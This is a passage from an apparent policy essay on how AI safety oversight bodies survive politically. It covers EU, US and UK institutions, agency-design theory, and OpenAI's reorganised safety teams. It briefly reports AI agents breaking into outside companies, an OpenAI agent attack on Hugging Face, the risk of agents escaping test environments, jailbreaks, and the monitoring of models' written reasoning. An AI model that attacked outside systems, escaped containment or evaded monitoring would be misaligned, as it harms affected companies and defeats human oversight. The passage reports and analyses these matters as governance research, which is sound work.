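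EU law therefore protects the supervision of AI models more strongly than it protects the office that does the supervising. If a future Commission broke up the Office and spread its staff across other departments, the Commission would still have a legal duty to supervise the models. The CAISI bill would do nearly the reverse by writing the center into law but leaving its access to models dependent on the companies' consent. The European arrangement protects the work, which matters more because a safety body lasts only if its work continues. But the arrangement works only if somebody makes the Commission carry out its duty, and demoralised or scattered staff might do the work badly without breaking the law.

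### New York's office

American states can also create AI bodies by statute. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets up an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers of the most advanced models and report on them every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The department is an established regulator with experience of supervising large companies. It already regulates banks and insurers and charges them for much of the cost.

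State politicians can close New York's office only by changing the law, which takes both chambers of the legislature and normally the governor. The more immediate threat comes from Washington, where President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Congress can override a state statute, which an executive order can't do, and the Great American AI Act would have put a three-year ban, which Congress could extend, on state laws about how companies build AI models. According to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of New York, California and Illinois would have become a federal matter. New York's office would have kept its statute and staff but had little left to enforce.

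This has become less likely since the November election. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the part of the package that covers catastrophic risks, so that it would override only weaker state laws.

### Why legislatures build weak agencies

Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that American agencies so often seem badly designed for their jobs because their design is a bargain between groups that want different things, including some that want the agency to fail.

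The supporters who create an agency know that they will lose power one day. If they give its managers wide discretion, their opponents may later appoint managers who use it to do very little. To prevent this, the supporters write detailed rules and deadlines into the statute. These rules make the agency harder to take over, but also slower and less able to adapt.

The supporters also rarely have enough votes to act alone. Their opponents may be unable to stop the agency, but they can demand a say in its design in return for letting the bill pass. They ask for extra procedures, authority split among several bodies, and many chances to appeal. When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1970, it put research on workplace hazards in a different department and gave appeals to a separate commission. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, created in 1972, at first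 normally had to invite outsiders to draft a safety standard before it could write one itself.

The CAISI bill has several features that fit Moe's account. The center would develop voluntary standards, its budget and number of experts would be limited, and its legal basis would expire. Babin's warning about future progress suggests that the sponsors kept the budget low at least partly to protect the bill's chances. A 29–0 vote is also easier to win for a center with no power to restrict companies.

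New York's law came out of a similar bargain. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul and legislators then negotiated these maximums down to $1 million and $3 million and added the oversight office.

The CAISI bill may be weak for a more innocent reason. Obernolte told the committee that nobody yet knew how much money the center would need or how many experts it should have. A legislator who wholeheartedly supports AI testing might therefore start small, and might want the statute to expire because the technology will have changed. Both explanations fit a small, temporary center, so we can't tell from the bill's text which is right. Congress's decisions once the facts are clearer would be better evidence. If AI testing turns out to need $100 million a year and Congress keeps the figure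 at $20 million, Moe's account will look stronger.

His argument also fits the United States better than other countries. In Britain, a governing party with a majority can design an agency without its opponents' votes. That agency may be more coherent, but the next majority can redesign it just as freely.

### A statute and a hostile director

With unusually large majorities in Congress, Democrats created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to protect customers from abuses by banks and lenders. They gave the bureau strong protection by letting the president dismiss its director only for cause and by funding it through the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, instead of a yearly vote in Congress.

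The Supreme Court removed the first protection in 2020, in *Seila Law v. CFPB*, and President Trump dismissed the director in February 2025. The new acting director, Russell Vought, was also the White House budget director. He told the staff to stop nearly all their work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

The second protection failed because the first was gone. Under the statute, the Federal Reserve transfers to the bureau the amount that the director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap. This protects the bureau from a hostile Congress, but a director who wants it to do nothing can request no money.

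Republicans in Congress then cut the cap in July 2025, from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses. They used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate rather than 60 votes. They had first tried to cut the cap to zero, but the Senate's adviser on its rules found that this did not qualify for the procedure. Opponents of a statutory agency may thus be able to take away much of its money even when they lack the votes to abolish it.

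The statute still helped. In April 2025, the bureau's leaders tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. A federal judge stopped them, in a case that continued into 2026. She could do this because Congress had ordered the bureau to perform certain tasks, such as handling consumers' complaints, which it couldn't do with almost no staff. CAISI's evaluators would have no comparable statute to rely on if a Commerce Secretary dismissed most of them.

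This suggests that an AI body's mandate would be stronger if it set specific duties. A statute that tells a center to "advance the science of AI evaluation" gives a judge little to enforce, because even a staff of three could claim to be doing it. If the statute instead requires the center to test every model above a stated size and send Congress the results within 60 days, neglect of that duty is easy to prove. The drawback is the one Moe described. If model size stops being a good sign of danger, the law will still require evaluators to test large models while smaller, more dangerous ones go unexamined.

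### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A legislature could once have tried to guard against a hostile director by creating an independent commission, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has mostly removed that option in the United States.

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose five members serve seven-year terms. By statute, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision in which the Court had upheld the same protection for FTC members.

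On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 against her and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, that officials who use it act on the president's behalf, and that the president can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, which the Court regarded as clear uses of executive power.

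The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI commission founded in 2027 would lack.

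Under the ruling, Congress may still be able to protect the members of an agency from dismissal if the agency exercises no executive power. A commission that could order a company to delay a dangerous model would be using executive power, so the president could dismiss its members on the day they issued the order. If the commission could only test models that companies volunteered and report its findings to Congress, its members might be protected. Legal independence may therefore be available mainly to the bodies with the least power over companies. Even this is uncertain, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. It also left open how far the president can directly remove lower-ranking officials, whom department heads appoint. CAISI's director may be one of them.

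Congress can still make a commission harder to control in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could require the Senate to confirm more officials, set a quorum (the minimum number of members who must be present for the commission to act), or require more than a simple majority for decisions. If three members of a five-member commission belong to the president's party, a rule that four must agree gives the other party a veto.

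These devices are better at stopping a commission from acting than at making it act. When President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, he left it with two members, one short of its quorum, and it could no longer decide cases. A president who wanted an AI commission to leave companies alone could do the same. The four-vote rule would also favour a company planning to launch a model in three weeks, because the company could go ahead unless four commissioners agreed in time to stop it.

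### Insulation and democratic control

The case against insulating agencies from the president is partly constitutional and partly democratic. Voters can't dismiss a commissioner, and if the president can't either, no elected official is clearly responsible for what the commissioner does. The Court added that freedom from the president often makes an agency more obedient to Congress, so it does not produce neutral rule by experts.

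This objection is strong when an AI body decides how much risk the public should accept. Suppose a model would speed up drug research but has a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. An evaluator has no special authority to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk, and voters have good reason to want that decision made by someone they can remove. The objection is much weaker when the evaluator is finding out what the model can do, because a president can't make the model safer by dismissing the person who tested it.

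Legislators could protect the testers and their right to publish, while leaving launch decisions to elected officials. But a finding of fact can embarrass a president as much as a decision can. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it reported weak job growth. The bureau, founded in 1884, only collects and publishes data. Its head had a four-year term but no protection from removal.

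Another option is a sunset clause, which ends a body or a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so elected politicians have to decide whether to keep it. The five-year limit in the CAISI bill is an example. A sunset clause also guards against a testing body outliving its usefulness.

A sunset clause reverses the advantage that a statute gives an AI body, because the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to keep the body rather than to close it. Suppose each has an 80% chance of wanting to keep it, independently of the others. Without the clause, the chance that all three want to close it is 0.2³, or 0.8%, ignoring the rare case of an overridden veto. With the clause, the chance that all three want to renew it is 0.8³, or 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of closure. If one party controls all three and they always agree, the chance of closure is 20% either way. The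 clause therefore makes closure more likely mainly under divided government, which is when a statute protects an agency most.

Legislators often renew a body by adding its renewal to a bill that has to pass. This improves the body's chances, but it also means that an unrelated dispute can block the renewal. Texas has set expiry dates for most of its state agencies since 1977, usually at intervals of about twelve years. In 2017, a dispute over other bills prevented legislators from renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, even though hardly anyone in the dispute wanted the licensing to stop. The governor had to call a special session to keep the board open.

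A review clause is safer for the body. It requires someone to examine the body's work by a fixed date, but the body continues whatever happens. Under the AI Act's review clause for the AI Office, the Commission must evaluate by 2 August 2028 how the office is working and whether it needs more powers or resources. This review is weak because the Commission will be judging part of itself and legislators are free to ignore the result. A legislature that wanted more control could give the review to an outside auditor and commit itself to a vote on the findings, with the body continuing if no vote took place.

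## How a body lasts without a statute

No statute protects UK AISI, yet it has outlasted two prime ministers and the department that housed it, and the government gave it more money in autumn 2026. Its reputation may explain this. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who studied the termination hazard with Lewis, argued in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) that an agency's reputation can protect it.

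### Carpenter's theory of reputation

Carpenter asked why some American agencies shaped national policy between 1862 and 1928 while others, under the same presidents and Congresses, only carried it out. He called an agency autonomous if it could act in ways that neither politicians nor organised interests would have chosen, and that they could not or would not stop.

In his account, an agency's staff first show that they can do something useful that nobody else does as well. Groups with little else in common then come to rely on them. A politician who closed or overruled the agency would then lose its services and anger several groups at once, so politicians usually leave it alone. Support from separate groups helps because an agency with only one group of supporters appears to serve only that group and is vulnerable when the group loses power.

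One of Carpenter's cases is the US Post Office. In 1896 it began delivering mail to farms on a few experimental routes, so that farmers no longer had to collect their letters in town. Farmers petitioned their congressmen for more routes, and in 1902 Congress made the service permanent. Postal officials had also won allies among moral reformers, who wanted lotteries and obscene material kept out of the mail. By 1912 the officials had persuaded Congress to let the Post Office run savings banks and carry parcels, over the opposition of bankers and private delivery companies.

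The Post Office was already a large department with legal authority and built its reputation over decades, whereas AISI is three years old and has no such authority. The example also shows that reputation and law aren't really alternatives, since the farm routes became popular first and got permanent legal status afterwards.

An internal safety team will find it harder to last this way. Its findings are usually confidential, so few people outside the company can rely on them, and the managers who do rely on them can also close the team.

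### How AISI acquired a rare skill

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute on 26 October 2023, a few days before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. According to Data Protection Report's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), its staff would test new types of AI and publish research that governments could use to make policy. Sunak's government hoped the institute would become an international scientific centre like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

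Few civil servants could do this work, so the AI Security Institute hired people from the companies it would be testing. It has told applicants that it recruited more than 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and was growing rapidly. Its 2025 job advertisements offered up to about £145,000 a year, roughly half of it a technical allowance on top of ordinary civil-service pay. The companies pay experienced researchers much more. The allowance is a weak point, because a minister could end it and cut the best evaluators' pay by about half without closing the institute.

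The AI Security Institute can also offer recruits influence. Its early 2026 job advertisement, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, mentions direct lines to the prime minister's office and calls the institute the best-funded team of its kind in the world. The Associated Press's comparison with CAISI implies a budget of about $80 million (roughly £60 million) a year.

Money and staff were not enough to get the institute access to unreleased models. In 2024 a House of Commons committee reported that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, which the MPs regarded as a breach of the agreement made at Sunak's summit (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Access has since improved a great deal without any change in the law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by December 2025 (Hansard, *AI Safety*,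 2025). In June 2026 another minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Narayan later told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every advanced model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Ministers have an interest in making the institute sound successful, and we can't tell from a count of models tested how long the evaluators had with each one or whether any company changed its plans as a result. But the contrast with 2024 is large enough that some of the improvement must be real.

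### Who relies on the institute

Companies get free testing from people who are good at breaking AI systems. Narayan wrote in March 2026, in an answer published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the institute had found a large number of vulnerabilities in the companies' models. Some of these are jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government press release on the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), describes a search for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on almost any harmful request. The institute's testers could still break every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes in one generation of models to several hours in the next.

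The same publication gave people outside government a reason to pay attention to the institute. It drew on two years of tests and showed, for example, that models' success on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Other evaluators also use Inspect, the institute's testing software, which anyone can download for free.

Ministers rely on the institute for advice. In late November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked it to publish its letter briefing him on the risk that AI systems would soon build their own successors. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

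The institute also has some support from business. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, had asked the government to give the institute more money, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls the increase a "welcome win". The institute's supporters want different things from it, as Carpenter's theory requires. But an industry may readily support a tester that cannot give it orders, and a tester that depends on this support is at some risk of capture.

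### A new prime minister and no parent department

The institute first faced serious political risk in July 2024, when Keir Starmer's Labour defeated Sunak's Conservatives. In Lewis's American data, a change of governing party made abolition more likely. Labour kept the institute but changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name the following February.

Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to which the institute belonged. Ball (2026) points out in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Sunak had created the department only three years earlier. The institute, a small research organisation, outlasted a ministry with a seat in the cabinet. Under Carpenter's theory, this happened because other departments could do most of DSIT's work, while nobody else in government could test unreleased models.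 But this is weak evidence for the theory because most of DSIT's other functions also moved instead of ending.

The institute is now in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of the government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, first published on 22 July, announced the transfer, and the AI Security Institute's official page confirms it. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, published two days later, specifies that the institute is in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That office also houses an AI Taskforce whose job is to transform public services and unlock growth. An evaluator who finds a reason not to use a model in hospitals now works close to people responsible for bringing AI into public services, though DSIT also had to promote AI while testing it.

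One drawback of the move is that cyber policy, which went to the culture department, is now separate from AI security work for the first time, The Record reports. Evaluators who want to know whether a model could attack a power station have to consult officials in another ministry. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Departures would hurt AISI more than an office that processes licences, because AISI is protected by its evaluators' skill and would lose it if twenty of the best left together.

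The AI Security Institute has had at least three directors since March 2025, when its team page listed Oliver Ilott in the post. By early 2026 Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director, according to *AI Security Institute* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Henry de Zoete held the post by September. Hogarth has been chair throughout, which may have given the staff some continuity.

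### The 2026 Budget

In the autumn 2026 Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute, as Professional Security Magazine's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says that the money is for testing new systems and developing technical standards, but does not give the period it covers. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, a rise of about two-thirds if the existing budget is near £60 million and stays in place.

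Healey also announced £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. Its work may overlap with AISI's. If the new unit hires its own experts and builds its own relationships with AI companies, a future chancellor looking for savings could decide that Britain doesn't need both.

More money shows that the government values the institute now, but it doesn't show that the institute is autonomous in Carpenter's sense. To show that, the institute would have to do something that ministers or companies disliked and come through unharmed. The November letter was alarming, but Burnham wanted it published. The institute would face a harder test if it found a serious flaw in a model whose developer was about to announce a large investment in Britain, and the institute's director wanted to publish the finding that week. Nobody outside government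 knows whether something like this has already happened and the director gave way.

### What goodwill does not guarantee

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the institute's position in *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe* (HC 689), published in November 2026. According to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology law, the committee regards the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but one whose work depends on voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talent. British law gives no one the power to demand access to a model, and it doesn't require companies to report incidents or near misses. Companies judge for themselves whether their systems meet their own safety thresholds, which vary between companies.

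Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reached similar conclusions by rating six arrangements for governing AI. He rated AISI "adequate" on accountability because it publishes so much. He rated it "failing" on corrigibility, meaning whether anyone can correct or halt a dangerous system, because companies can withdraw access whenever they like and the institute can't block a release. If a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's judgements, but the facts behind the "failing" rating are not in dispute.

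The problem is growing because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. The institute raised this concern in its November letter, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026). An agreement to share models shortly before launch doesn't help with a model that has no launch date. The letter relied partly on figures that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to share, many of them the companies' own estimates, and the institute had no power to check them.

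American politics can also interrupt access. In the Lords debate in June, a peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. A British statute would be of limited help, because a company given contradictory orders by the British and US governments would probably obey the US government.

Parliament has also had trouble with access. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), since renamed, wrote to de Zoete on 7 September that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The committee made the request in the month the institute changed departments, so the delay may not have been deliberate. But a statute could have required the institute to report to Parliament every year, whoever was in charge.

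### Empower the institute or create a regulator

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a new regulator separate from AISI. Ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service already running.

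This division answers the democratic objection to insulating evaluators from elected politicians. It may also protect the institute's findings, because managers who had to decide which risks were acceptable and defend those decisions in court might start to prefer findings that were easy to defend.

Others want to give the powers to AISI itself. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* argues for establishing the institute in law with regulatory powers, and quotes an earlier promise by Peter Kyle, later the science secretary, to make AI companies release their safety data by law. This would avoid spending years recruiting already scarce experts for a new regulator. Starmer's government once planned a related bill, according to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. The bill, which never appeared, would have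 made the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turned the institute into an arm's-length body, further from ministers' daily control.

A third arrangement would give the institute a legal right to see models but no power over their release. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch works roughly like this. Its inspectors can demand evidence after a crash, but only the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

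Peers who want the institute to have statutory powers can try to amend a bill that the government already plans to pass, instead of waiting for an AI bill. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that members of the House of Lords have proposed amendments on AI. But the government has a majority in the House of Commons, which can remove anything the Lords add. An amendment that ministers oppose is therefore useful mainly for getting a promise from them.

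So far ministers have not supported statutory powers for the institute. When an MP asked about them in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A hospital regulator, for example, would oversee AI in hospitals. This is sensible for a program that reads X-rays, but it leaves out dangers that arise before anyone uses a model for a particular purpose, such as an agent escaping from a company's test environment.

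The position softened a little in August 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies that summer. Narayan said ministers would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. In November Burnham called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risk. He sought this through an international agreement and asked the companies to cooperate in the meantime, but did not announce a law requiring it.

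### Would legal powers cost cooperation?

At present a company can show the institute more than any law would require. An engineer can mention in a meeting that a safeguard fails in Welsh, and the evaluators can help her fix it. If the evaluators could fine her employer, its lawyers would probably want to attend the meeting and to send the institute only what the statute listed. Companies might also delay releasing models in Britain, which is a much smaller market than the United States or the EU.

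Suppose that under a voluntary system, nine of ten developers give the institute six weeks with each model and answer questions freely, and the tenth refuses. Under a law, all ten give four weeks and answer through lawyers. The institute then learns less about the nine but something about the tenth. The law may be a bad exchange if the tenth company is just small and disorganised, but it is worth a great deal if the company refused because its own tests went badly.

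A law could also help the cooperative companies. A developer that waits for test results may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a duty that applies to both removes that disadvantage. This may partly explain why some developers now support legislation. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory safety requirements and independent assessment. It also notes that rich companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than their rivals. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for legislation in November 2026 that included testing and independent evaluators.

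Asking for legal duties doesn't commit either company to obey a British regulator that wants to stop a release, and both may become less enthusiastic when they see a draft. But because they are two of the institute's most important partners, their request makes it harder to argue that any legal duty would end cooperation.

Keeping the regulator separate would preserve some of the goodwill, but only if the law limited what the institute could tell it. If the institute passed on every flaw an engineer mentioned, engineers would treat the two bodies as one. Air accident law deals with a similar problem by restricting the use of witness statements outside the investigation. An AI law could let the institute keep informal conversations confidential while requiring it to report any danger above a stated level.

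A separate regulator could strengthen or weaken the institute's position. If the regulator had to obtain the institute's evidence before stopping a release, it couldn't easily do without the institute. If it instead hired its own evaluators and used its statute to demand models directly, companies would have less reason to give the institute anything voluntarily, and the two bodies would compete for the same few hundred experts.

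## What companies have given their safety teams and taken back

No statute protects an internal safety team, so it depends on the company's managers, mainly for a reporting line, staff, computing power, access to models and a say over their release. Managers can take back each of these separately, and people outside the company may never find out. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which has reorganised its safety work several times and whose former staff have talked about it in public.

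### The parts of an internal mandate

A safety team's reporting line determines who hears its warnings first and can decide not to pass them on. A senior manager can change that line with a memo. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Outsiders learned of the change because Wired reported on the memo.

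Managers can also dismiss a team's staff, move them or stop replacing those who leave. Outsiders notice when well-known researchers leave but often can't tell why. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

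The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, while METR investigated that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he said OpenAI gave him only a spoken explanation, that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs. Its security officers found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher. OpenAI has declined to argue the case in public, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

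Research executives usually decide how much computing power a safety team gets. If they cut it, the team can lose its influence over a launch even if the launch rules stay the same. Suppose an evaluator needs 1,000 chips for two weeks to test a model, and the launch is three weeks away. If she gets only 500 chips, the test takes four weeks and ends a week after the launch. She still has the right to object before the launch, but she has no results to support an objection, and outsiders would see only that the launch happened on time.

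Access to models is probably the hardest part for outsiders to observe, because companies rarely publish when their own testers received each version. Access can also become less useful even if no one withdraws it. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they act, and evaluators can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. The three dismissed researchers had warned inside OpenAI about new designs that might make models harder to understand. An evaluator with full access to such a model could still learn less from it. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that preserving this kind of monitoring needs a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

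A safety team's say over release comes from the company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. Executives decide whether to accept it, and a committee of the board oversees them. Because the framework is public, outsiders can compare its versions and see when the company has weakened a rule, but they usually can't see when an executive rejects a recommendation.

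Outside evaluators who work inside a company might notice some of these losses. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that METR's staff would get "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools, though it told employees not to share model designs with the evaluators. OpenAI said it had run a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research. According to Hindustan Times, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

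### The computing power promised to Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. ("Compute" means computing power, mostly from specialised chips.)

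The team needed that vast amount of computing power to scale up the work of an AI system it wanted to build, which would do alignment research about as well as a person. The team also planned to test its methods by deliberately training models with harmful aims and checking whether it could detect those models.

About six people familiar with the team told the magazine Fortune that it never received close to 20% of OpenAI's computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team instead got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets.

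OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%, according to one of these people. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. It also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and AI companies' computing power was growing fast. If OpenAI had 100 units at that time and its total tripled every year, 5 units a year would be 5% of the total in the first year but only 0.2% in the fourth. Even on the most generous reading, 20 units every year, the share would fall below 1% by the fourth year.

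OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have argued that other teams' work counted towards the 20%. Kahn's article contains no such defence because the company didn't respond to his questions.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because, they said, they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Some may also have been angry with the company. But when Leike resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, which supports the main claim.

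The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever left the board and never went back to work. One source said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If the five are right, the team lost resources because Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for them, had lost that influence, and a public promise from the company did not make up for the loss.

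Outsiders could have checked a promise that stated a number of chip-hours for each quarter, named the teams whose use counted, and let an auditor publish the total. Managers could still have broken it, but the published total would have shown that they had.

### Four units at OpenAI

OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024, a little over ten months into its four-year plan. The table compares it with three other units that OpenAI has closed or reportedly closed.

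| Unit | Lifetime | Stated purpose | Staff and duties | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | About 25 remaining staff moved to other teams, and wider research groups took over the work | Integrating the work across its research would help it meet its safety goals |
| AGI Readiness | Start date unclear; closed October 2024 | Advise on whether the company and the world were ready for AI as capable as people | The leader left, and the others moved to other teams | It supported the leader's decision to do policy research elsewhere |
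| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Help staff and the public understand the company's mission | Six or seven people moved to other teams, and the leader became chief futurist | A routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company |
| Preparedness | October 2023 to July 2026, or still open (disputed) | Assess catastrophic risks from its models and design safeguards | Separate leaders handle biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and self-improving AI | It has not disbanded the team, and these leaders report to the head of safety |

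The three units with known start dates existed for a combined total of about five years. If two of them closed, the yearly closure rate was about 40%, and if all three did, it was about 60%. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the average yearly risk of closure that Lewis found for federal agencies. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the table includes only units that somebody reported closed. It leaves out OpenAI's safety systems group, for example, which kept going after Lilian Weng handed it to Heidecke in 2024.

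None of the four cases involved mass dismissals. OpenAI moved the staff to other teams, so on paper it lost little expertise. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold Superalignment into its broader research. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they wanted more rigorous testing of the models under development and less theoretical work on how to control much stronger ones later.

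Many of the people who could have continued the theoretical work left anyway. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures by that August, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Those three, Sutskever and Leike were among the twelve people who wrote the team's main paper, a December 2023 study of using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. A company that closes a safety team can keep its function only if the staff who know how to do the work are willing to stay.

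OpenAI's explanation for closing its AGI Readiness team accounts better for the departure of the team's leader, Miles Brundage, than for the closure. Brundage wanted more independence in his research than he had at OpenAI, but the company could have replaced him. Mission Alignment is a weaker example of lost safety work, because the team mostly explained the company's purpose and didn't test models.

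### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Dent (2026) summarised the report in *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, also presented the closure as fact at first. OpenAI then told her outlet, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The outlet added the denial and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI issued its denial.

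In both accounts, separate senior staff are responsible for different dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking. OpenAI adds that they all report to Saachi Jain, whom it calls its head of safety. The accounts differ on whether these staff still form a Preparedness team.

Whether OpenAI's Preparedness team ended in July depends partly on the definition, as with government agencies. Boin and colleagues count any split as an ending, so by their rule it did. By Lewis's stricter test for termination, it would probably count as a survivor, because OpenAI reassigned its duties instead of ending them.

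OpenAI did change its Preparedness team, however. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, would now focus on self-improving AI systems. OpenAI's statement mentions a leader for that subject, who may be Scandinaro, but doesn't name a new head for the whole team. According to Calcalist, the company described the change as integrating safety more deeply into development. It would have had little reason to say this if the team had simply continued as before.

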